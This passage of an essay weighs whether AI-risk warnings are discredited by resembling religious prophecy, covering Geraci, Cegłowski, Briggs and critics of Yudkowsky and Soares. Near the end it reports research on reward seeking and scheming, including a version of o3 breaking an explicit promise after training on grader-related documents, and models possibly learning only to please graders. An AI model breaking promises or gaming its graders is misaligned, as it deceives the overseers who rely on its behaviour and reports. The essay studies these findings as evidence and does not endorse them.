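In August 2025 Geraci told the Associated Press, in the story that Broadband Breakfast republished, that the language people use about AI had changed little since he began studying it, but that its reach surprised him. "What was once very weird is kind of everywhere," he said. He thought human beings are "deeply, profoundly, inherently religious", and that AI might appeal to people in Silicon Valley who have put aside the usual ways of seeking transcendence and meaning.

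One exchange in the story strikingly supports Geraci. When the reporter asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually answered "Yes", and said that his expectations about technology affect his attitude to being here and what he does. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence, is a less clear case. He called the technology "godlike", but the comparison to a prophet was the reporter's. If all human beings are inherently religious, then the people who think Hinton is wrong are religious too, so pointing out the religion on one side does not help anyone choose between them.

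Geraci returned to Moravec on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, in an interview released around the summer of 2026. He believes Moravec used religious language on purpose. Moravec was not a Christian, but Geraci recalls that Moravec's wife is a pastor. Moravec probably did not think of himself as religious in the way Geraci did. The two never discussed it. When Geraci spent a summer in Pittsburgh and asked to meet, Moravec replied that he was too busy "making it happen" to talk. Geraci thinks Kurzweil was more open about the parallel, since Kurzweil had spoken to Unitarian Universalist congregations.

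Deliberate borrowing makes the resemblance between the texts easier to explain, but it is weaker evidence that the beliefs came from religion. A writer can reach a technical forecast without drawing on religion, then take phrases from the Bible to make it sound momentous. Geraci still thinks these men also absorbed their culture's Christianity. He said in the same interview that they wrote in a century when technology seemed able to produce either horror or wonder.

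### His later remarks on the technology

Geraci has said much less about what AI can do, and most of it is sceptical. In the 2024 article he wrote that in 2023 AGI "still lurked far away on the horizon", despite the alarm over ChatGPT. He argued that a language model produces text that could be an answer, without regard for what the correct answer is, and so does not know anything.

At the end of the article, Geraci says that researchers who work on "value alignment", such as Yudkowsky, worry that machines will not share human values. He worries instead that robots will share them "all too well", and will pursue power and profit rather than a just world. He therefore accepts that a capable machine could have harmful aims, but disagrees about where they would come from. Geraci expects a machine to copy the worst of its makers, whereas the argument from instrumental convergence is that a machine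 with almost any goal has reason to seek power. The two worries are compatible, and a machine that sought power for either reason would be dangerous.

Geraci told the Associated Press in 2025 that ChatGPT "isn't even remotely, vaguely, plausibly conscious". Someone could agree with him and still think that AI may kill everyone, because the usual warnings do not depend on whether AI is conscious. Bostrom's paperclip machine, for example, does not need to feel anything to destroy everything.

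In the other comment, Geraci said that twenty years earlier "that fantasy, true or not" had not earned anyone very much, but now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". That is a fair reason to look for better evidence than Altman's word, but it applies to anyone with something to sell and has nothing to do with religion. It is also a reason to doubt Altman's dates for AGI more than the warnings of people like Hinton, who began to speak publicly about the dangers in 2023, after he had left his job at Google.

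On Hunger for Wholeness in 2026, Geraci said he was "on the fence" about superintelligence and not convinced that it was coming. He may have become less doubtful since 2024, but the two remarks are hard to compare because in 2024 he was discussing how far off AGI was, not whether superintelligence would arrive at all.

Geraci finds "superabundance", the idea that machines will produce so much that everyone can live well without working, harder to believe in than superintelligence. When he first read Moravec, he could see how a roboticist might extrapolate to uploaded minds, but he was puzzled by Moravec's suggestion that everyone would own shares in the robot companies and live on the income. He could not see why the inventor of a robot that does all the work would give the shares to everybody else. He made the same complaint about Musk, who has said that people need not save for retirement.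 Geraci said that if everyone is going to get a share, now would be as good a time as any to start.

This objection to the hopeful half of Apocalyptic AI rests on how people behave rather than on where the hope came from. It doesn't count against the warnings. If anything, a world with superintelligence and no sharing is one of the worse futures people worry about.

Geraci's answer is government regulation. In AI and Faith's *Exploring Technology, Faith, and the Future*, an undated interview from before he moved to Knox College, he said governments should subsidise people who build tools for the public good and penalise those whose tools do harm. On the podcast he added that Adam Smith had expected inequality and had wanted the government to redistribute wealth. Geraci doubts that good values will be enough without such rules, because someone brought up with good values may still take a $400,000-a-year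 job at a company that ignores them. The regulation he describes is mainly about who benefits from AI. Yudkowsky also wants regulation, but his aim is to stop companies from building superintelligence, so Geraci's support for regulation does not show that he shares Yudkowsky's fear.

### A more responsible myth

Geraci self-published *Futureproofing Humanity* in January 2026. It grew out of a course he taught on extinction and the technologies that people hope will prevent it, with units on genetic engineering, robotics and AI, and space flight. He added urban design when he turned the course into a book. In the process, he found that he had become a moral philosopher, which he had never really been in his scholarship.

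Geraci (2026), in *Futureproofing Humanity*, discusses a story that combines existential risk with technological salvation. In this story, the universe is dangerous, with asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and AI among the threats. Futurists respond that only extraordinary investment in technology can save humanity from extinction. They also hope that the same technologies will make people immortal and carry them to distant stars. AI is therefore both a danger and part of the rescue in this story.

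In this book, Geraci extends his comparison between AI and religion from salvation to catastrophe. In 2010 he argued that promises of a machine heaven helped bring in money for robotics and AI. He now argues that people also use the threat of extinction to justify that spending. This argument fits futurists who answer every danger with more technology, but it fits people who want AI development stopped much less well, because they are asking companies to give up an investment.

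Geraci thinks the modern world needs a myth, but a responsible one, committed to a shared human "and possibly posthuman" civilisation. By a myth or story he means more than a false tale. In Hunger for Wholeness' *Future-Proofing Humanity and Building a Global Mind with Robert Geraci*, he described it as the collective story that people tell through their machines, governments and economies. He called the present story violent and said that people need to learn to tell better ones.

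His model is the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, a poem from ancient Mesopotamia about a king who seeks eternal life after his friend dies and comes home without it. Geraci thinks the poem really glorifies human civilisation, which is imperfect but worth having and improving, though readers usually concentrate on the king's quest. The poem suits his purpose because it puts civilisation, which people build together, in the place that Moravec and Kurzweil gave to escaping death. He also remarked that the best stories are ones whose end we do not know. This view differs sharply from the ancient apocalypses, in which God has already fixed the ending, and from Kurzweil's curve.

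However, a government can't use a better story to decide how much to spend on asteroids and how much on AI. It would need to know how likely each disaster is and how to prevent it, and a myth can be humane and responsible while being wrong about both.

### Whether he treats religion as a reason for disbelief

In his articles and interviews from these years, Geraci never argues that the danger from AI is unreal because people talk about it in religious terms. He also repeatedly declines, as he did in 2010, to make the same argument about AI's promises. He told AI and Faith that the religious side of these promises was obvious "regardless of the actual likelihood" that they would come true. In the 2024 article he called the belief that humans will become immortal and godlike "transparently religious", and said he would "neither support nor reject" the old or the new forms of immortal salvation.

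Geraci also does not use "religious" as a term of abuse. Much of that article is about how European colonisers in southern Africa said that the Khoikhoi people had no religion when they wanted Khoikhoi land, and used this to class them as savages. He even proposes that people will recognise a machine as their equal partly by its interest in religion. He is therefore unlikely to think that calling a belief religious refutes it.

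Some of his phrases sound somewhat dismissive. He called the expectation of AGI a "fantasy", although he immediately added "true or not". In the undated interview, he called mind uploading Silicon Valley's "de facto religion" and gave this as a reason not to let the industry write its own rules. But his objection was that one group would impose its values on everyone else, which would be a fair objection even if uploading worked.

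Geraci's refusals to take sides all concern salvation, so they do not settle what he thinks of the danger. The best evidence on that is indirect. On Hunger for Wholeness he listed AI among the things that could drive humanity extinct, along with war, engineered viruses, supervolcanoes and asteroids. He pointed to the geological record for the last two, but for AI he mentioned only "Terminator scenarios" and did not estimate how likely they are. He did not say why he doubts that superintelligence is coming, and in particular he did not cite the idea's resemblance to religion. His remarks therefore do not support Thelot's conclusion that the warnings should count for less.

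## Whether religious resemblance counts against a claim about AI risk

Thelot concludes that the similarities between AI warnings and older prophecies make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy" and that the warnings are mainly interesting for the old, buried fears they reveal. Several of the six stages behind this conclusion fit AI badly, but even if all six fit perfectly, a government would still need a reason to think that a warning resembling religious prophecy is less likely to be true, or less worth acting on, than other warnings. Thelot gives no separate argument for this step, though the essay's list of failed prophecies suggests one. Other critics of AI risk have offered their own arguments, which vary widely in strength.

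### A religious origin

The simplest argument, that the fear of AI is false because it descends from religious prophecy, commits the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. Geraci never argued this way, even about the promises of a machine heaven.

*Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, one of the best-known sceptics about AI risk, contains a good counterexample to the idea that a claim must be false if it resembles a religious belief. Cegłowski describes the alchemists, who searched for a Philosopher's Stone that would turn base metals into gold. Physicists can now do this, although the gold is radioactive. The alchemists had no good grounds for expecting it, so the case doesn't vindicate them, but anyone who had declared transmutation impossible because mystics believed in it would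 have been wrong.

A belief's origin matters when a person has no other reason to hold it. Someone who fears AI only because the story feels familiar should drop the belief on realizing this, since the story would feel familiar whether or not the danger was real. They should then judge the risk by the remaining evidence, which may support a high probability or a low one. People who warn about AI offer other reasons, such as instrumental convergence, and someone who has never heard of the Book of Revelation can check that reasoning.

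### Failed predictions

Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. Their failure suggests a better argument against claims about AI risk than one based on the claims' religious origins.

Briggs (2022) made this argument in *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Briggs imagines a man who announces that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that people will have heaven on Earth if they prepare, and will all die or suffer something worse if they don't. Briggs thinks that most arguments for large investments in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have the same form. All earlier claims of this form have been wrong, so Briggs gives them "very close to zero weight". Surveys of experts would not change this much, in Briggs's view, because trusting the experts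 on earlier prophecies would also have misled people.

This is a legitimate way to reason. To estimate how likely something is, forecasters often begin with a reference class, a group of similar past cases. If a listener knows nothing else about the man, the record of similar men is the best evidence available.

It is hard to decide which cases belong in the group. Briggs chose claims that a godlike being may arrive soon and bring either heaven or ruin. A commenter replied with other warnings of sudden change: a physicist in 1942 who says that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor in January 2020 who wants to lock down a province because of a new disease, and a scout in 1519 who tells the Aztec court that strangers have landed in giant boats. In the commenter's version of the Aztec story, some priests think a god has returned. Because the priests' forecasts have always failed, a sensible Aztec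 ignores the whole report, and the invaders soon destroy the empire.

The commenter argued that European conquest resembles the worry about AI at least as closely as Christianity does, because small groups with better technology overwhelmed much larger societies. The commenter also cited the Musket Wars in New Zealand, in which Māori tribes that obtained European guns early used them against their neighbours. As many as 3,000 battles and raids followed between 1807 and 1837. Tribes ahead in the arms race gained territory, but the Māori as a whole suffered terribly.

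These cases show that Briggs's class is not the only reasonable one, but they are biased too, because the commenter picked warnings that came true. A fair list would include the strange ships that sailed away and the new diseases that died out. Also, the Aztec scout could see the boats, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. The starting estimate could be close to zero or uncomfortably high, depending on the class.

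The record of failed predictions is also less informative about extinction than it seems. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay, points out that no one can look back on a history in which humanity died out. Survivors would therefore see only failed predictions of extinction, even if some forecasters had judged the risk well. This argument doesn't make a date taken from a Bible verse more credible, and forecasters can still build a track record on smaller catastrophes, which leave witnesses.

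The student, who cites Geraci for the religious parallel, proposes a sensible test. Anyone who predicts the end of the world should show how the prediction differs from the failed ones and why the difference makes it credible. Climate scientists pass this test because one review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all of them correctly projected warming and ten matched the observed rate. In the student's view, AI researchers fail it because their field has a long history of promising too much. A British report of 1973 found widespread disappointment with AI, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which received $850 million from the government, ended in 1992 having achieved little. The student concludes that effective altruists should give climate change priority over AI alignment, though AI is still a risk.

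This evidence is weaker now, because AI systems do much of what the field once failed to deliver. It also concerned how soon capable machines would arrive, not whether they would be safe. Another commenter on Briggs's post used the example of the man who announces God's coming. If anyone could pray to this god and get real benefits, if companies were earning billions from prayer, and if the prayers worked better every year, the commenter argued, people would be right to take the god's arrival seriously.

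Cegłowski made a broader version of the argument in a talk. He imagined visitors in robes who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Taking the "inside view" means considering their arguments, which may be so good that the listener can't answer them. Taking the "outside view" means ignoring the arguments and noticing the robes, the remote compound and the way the visitors speak in unison. He thought AI risk looked bad from the outside view and called it "Religion 2.0", with a godlike being, a feeling of urgency and a constant need for money. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended the talk ten years later.

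The outside view is useful to people who know that clever arguments can fool them, but Cegłowski also gave about ten arguments on the merits. He argued, for example, that intelligence may not be a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing, and that being more intelligent does not guarantee control over others, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier.

Cegłowski's talk opens with a case in which the outside view would have been little use. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether burning nitrogen could keep the reaction going and found a satisfactory margin of safety, without considering whether the fear sounded religious. Cegłowski thought AI was different because physicists understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas AI risk was "string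 theory for computer programmers", which could not be tested by experiment with the technology of the time. On that reasoning, the outside view should count for less as experiments become possible.

### What believers want

Some critics argue that people hold the belief because it meets an emotional need. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, told the Associated Press that people turn to cults when the future feels scary and uncertain, and that technology leaders are doing much the same with billions of dollars behind them. Cegłowski thought the idea of building a god lets atheists "rationalize their way into the comforts of faith".

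People who believe they might prevent extinction could find a great deal of meaning in that role, even if the prospect of extinction is not comforting. Cegłowski complained of people who see themselves as lone heroes saving the world. So the explanation may be true of some people who warn about AI.

How much this matters depends on what a listener relies on. A person who believes in the danger because experts do should care about the experts' motives, just as a jury cares about a witness's. According to *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, Ord's high estimate of the risk from AI rests mainly on the opinions of AI researchers, so a longing for meaning among those researchers would weaken the estimate. But an author's wish to feel important does not weaken an argument or experiment that other people can check.

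Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine learning researcher at MIT, doesn't fit the usual account of the believer, because he fears AI but doesn't believe in the paradise Kurzweil predicts. In 2023, as president of the Future of Life Institute, he helped lead an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of powerful systems, and more than 33,000 people signed it. But when the Associated Press asked him about transhumanist theories like Kurzweil's, he said the scientific case was "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife". A longing for machine immortality therefore doesn't explain his warnings, though he may find meaning in the campaign itself, and his example can't show what motivates everyone else.

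Tegmark also uses the religious comparison against the companies. He told the same reporter that some of them are engaged in a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God". His charge is no better as evidence about AI risk than the same charge against people who warn about AI, because the companies' hopes do not determine whether what they build will be dangerous.

Even people who take the danger of AI seriously use the religious label against one another. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, sets out the risks at length but asks readers to avoid "doomerism", which for him includes "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was narrowing the range of possible actions and "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". The objection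 is fair if the label is used instead of answering the argument, because someone can reach an alarming conclusion by sober reasoning, and calling it quasi-religious doesn't identify a mistake in it.

### Claims that nobody can test

The most serious argument concerns method. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, as "more theology than science". The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the book being wrong, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives.

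They call the book "theology" because, they argue, Yudkowsky and Soares theorise about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, rely on parables and long chains of abstract reasoning, and make no predictions about today's AI that could turn out wrong. They mean more than that the book sounds religious or is false. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, because flat-Earthers at least start from something they observed. The strength of this criticism doesn't depend on whether the book resembles apocalyptic religion.

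Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI preferences its makers did not intend, much as evolution left humans with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had already written that a chatbot trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever its real goals were. Their critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies is trying to poison the office, a suspicion that the cookies don't rule out but that nothing supports.

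They also expect AI to spend a long time at intermediate levels of power. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily conquer the world. If AI does spend a long time at that level, developers will have time to notice and fix problems, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think there will be only one decisive test.

S.K., replying to Barnett and colleagues' essay, pointed out that no known AI could survive without people or take over the world. A model that had no chance of succeeding might never try, so the lack of attempts is weak evidence about more capable models. Another reader, commenting on a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that logical arguments also count as evidence and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable.

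These replies show that a claim can be hard to test and still be true, but they don't justify the near certainty that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses. The optimists have a similar problem. Nobody has tested their claim that gradual fixes will keep working, and if both sides expect today's chatbots to be friendly, that friendliness can't show which side is right about superintelligence.

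However, researchers can now test some parts of the argument, including the claims that training can give a model aims its developers did not intend and that a capable model would pursue such aims consistently.

- Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that a late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke an explicit promise 87 percent of the time after further training on documents in which its automated grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when the documents had the grader reward honesty, compared with 40 and 24 percent for an earlier version.
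- Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that the longer models reasoned and acted, the more their errors varied at random, which counts against the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.
- *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to predict that more varied training makes models likelier to seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, a prediction that experiments could refute.

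The first result supports part of Yudkowsky's case, but the o3 versions had not been through safety training, and Barnett and colleagues already accepted that models may cheat to get a better score. The result does weaken their argument that the growing obedience of models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is evidence that developers can make AI safer by fixing problems as they appear. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* agrees that visible misbehaviour is falling in leading models, but asks whether the models are only getting better at doing what they believe a grader rewards. The o3 experiment is a way to distinguish this from a real improvement in behaviour.

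### How much a resemblance should count

A calculation with invented figures shows what must be true for the argument from failed predictions to work. Suppose a warning of catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of being true before anyone considers whether it resembles religion, and that 40 percent of true warnings and 80 percent of false ones resemble religious prophecy.

Out of 1,000 such warnings, 100 would be true and 900 false. The resemblance would appear in 40 of the true warnings and 720 of the false ones. Of the 760 warnings with the resemblance, 40 would be true, so noticing it lowers the probability that a warning is true from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

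Now suppose we find evidence that appears for 50 percent of true warnings and 5 percent of false ones, making it ten times as likely if the warning is true. Suppose also that this evidence is independent of the religious resemblance, meaning that among true warnings the evidence is equally common with or without the resemblance, and the same holds among false warnings.

| Warnings counted | True | False | Chance of being true |
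|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10 percent |
| Those that resemble religion | 40 | 720 | about 5 percent |
| Those that resemble religion and have the evidence | 20 | 36 | about 36 percent |

Without the resemblance, the same evidence would have raised the probability to about 53 percent. The resemblance therefore lowers the probability, but it has much less effect than the evidence. If 60 percent of true warnings and 60 percent of false ones resembled religion, the resemblance would leave the probability at 10 percent before the evidence was considered.

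Nobody has measured the real percentages. Thelot's list contains only predictions that failed, so it can't show how often people have described real dangers in religious terms. Briggs later suggested that people from cultures shaped by Abrahamic religion may use messianic language to express their hopes and fears about AI, and warned against treating the resemblance as a reason for complacency. If people use such language for every very large danger, it will be about as common in true warnings as in false ones. A reader who has already lowered the starting estimate because past prophecies failed should be careful not to count those failures again.

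Even if the probability fell to 5 percent, the warnings would not be a minor concern for policy. In the invented example, a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths. Cegłowski rightly distrusts arguments that multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, but his objection applies better to trillions of imagined future lives than to a 5 percent risk to people already alive. A government could reach Thelot's conclusion only if the probability fell much further or it had reason to think that no policy would help.

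### Promises of an AI paradise

The same test applies to the promises. Kurzweil expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, according to the same Associated Press story. In an earlier essay quoted in that story, Amodei imagines AI defeating most diseases and lifting billions out of poverty within five to ten years.

Kurzweil's promise is closer to religion than most warnings about AI are, since Geraci made his comparison to describe salvation. Cegłowski counted four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal: it could upload their minds, resurrect them in a simulation, keep their bodies young or, if we already live in a simulation, persuade whoever runs it to restore a backup. Wishful thinking is also a more natural explanation for such hopes than for a fear of extinction.

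Resembling religion doesn't prove these promises false, and some are easier to test than others. A clinical trial can show whether an AI-designed drug cures a disease, but it is much less clear what experiment could show that a scanned mind is the same person. Amodei's hopes for medicine and Kurzweil's hopes for immortality therefore deserve different estimates of how likely they are, even if both sound like the Book of Revelation.

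Like the warnings, many of the promises assume that AI will become far more capable than people. If a resemblance to religion makes that assumption less likely to be true, it lowers the probability of paradise as well as of extinction. A government that ignores the warnings for this reason should not then subsidise AI companies for promising a superintelligence that will cure everything.
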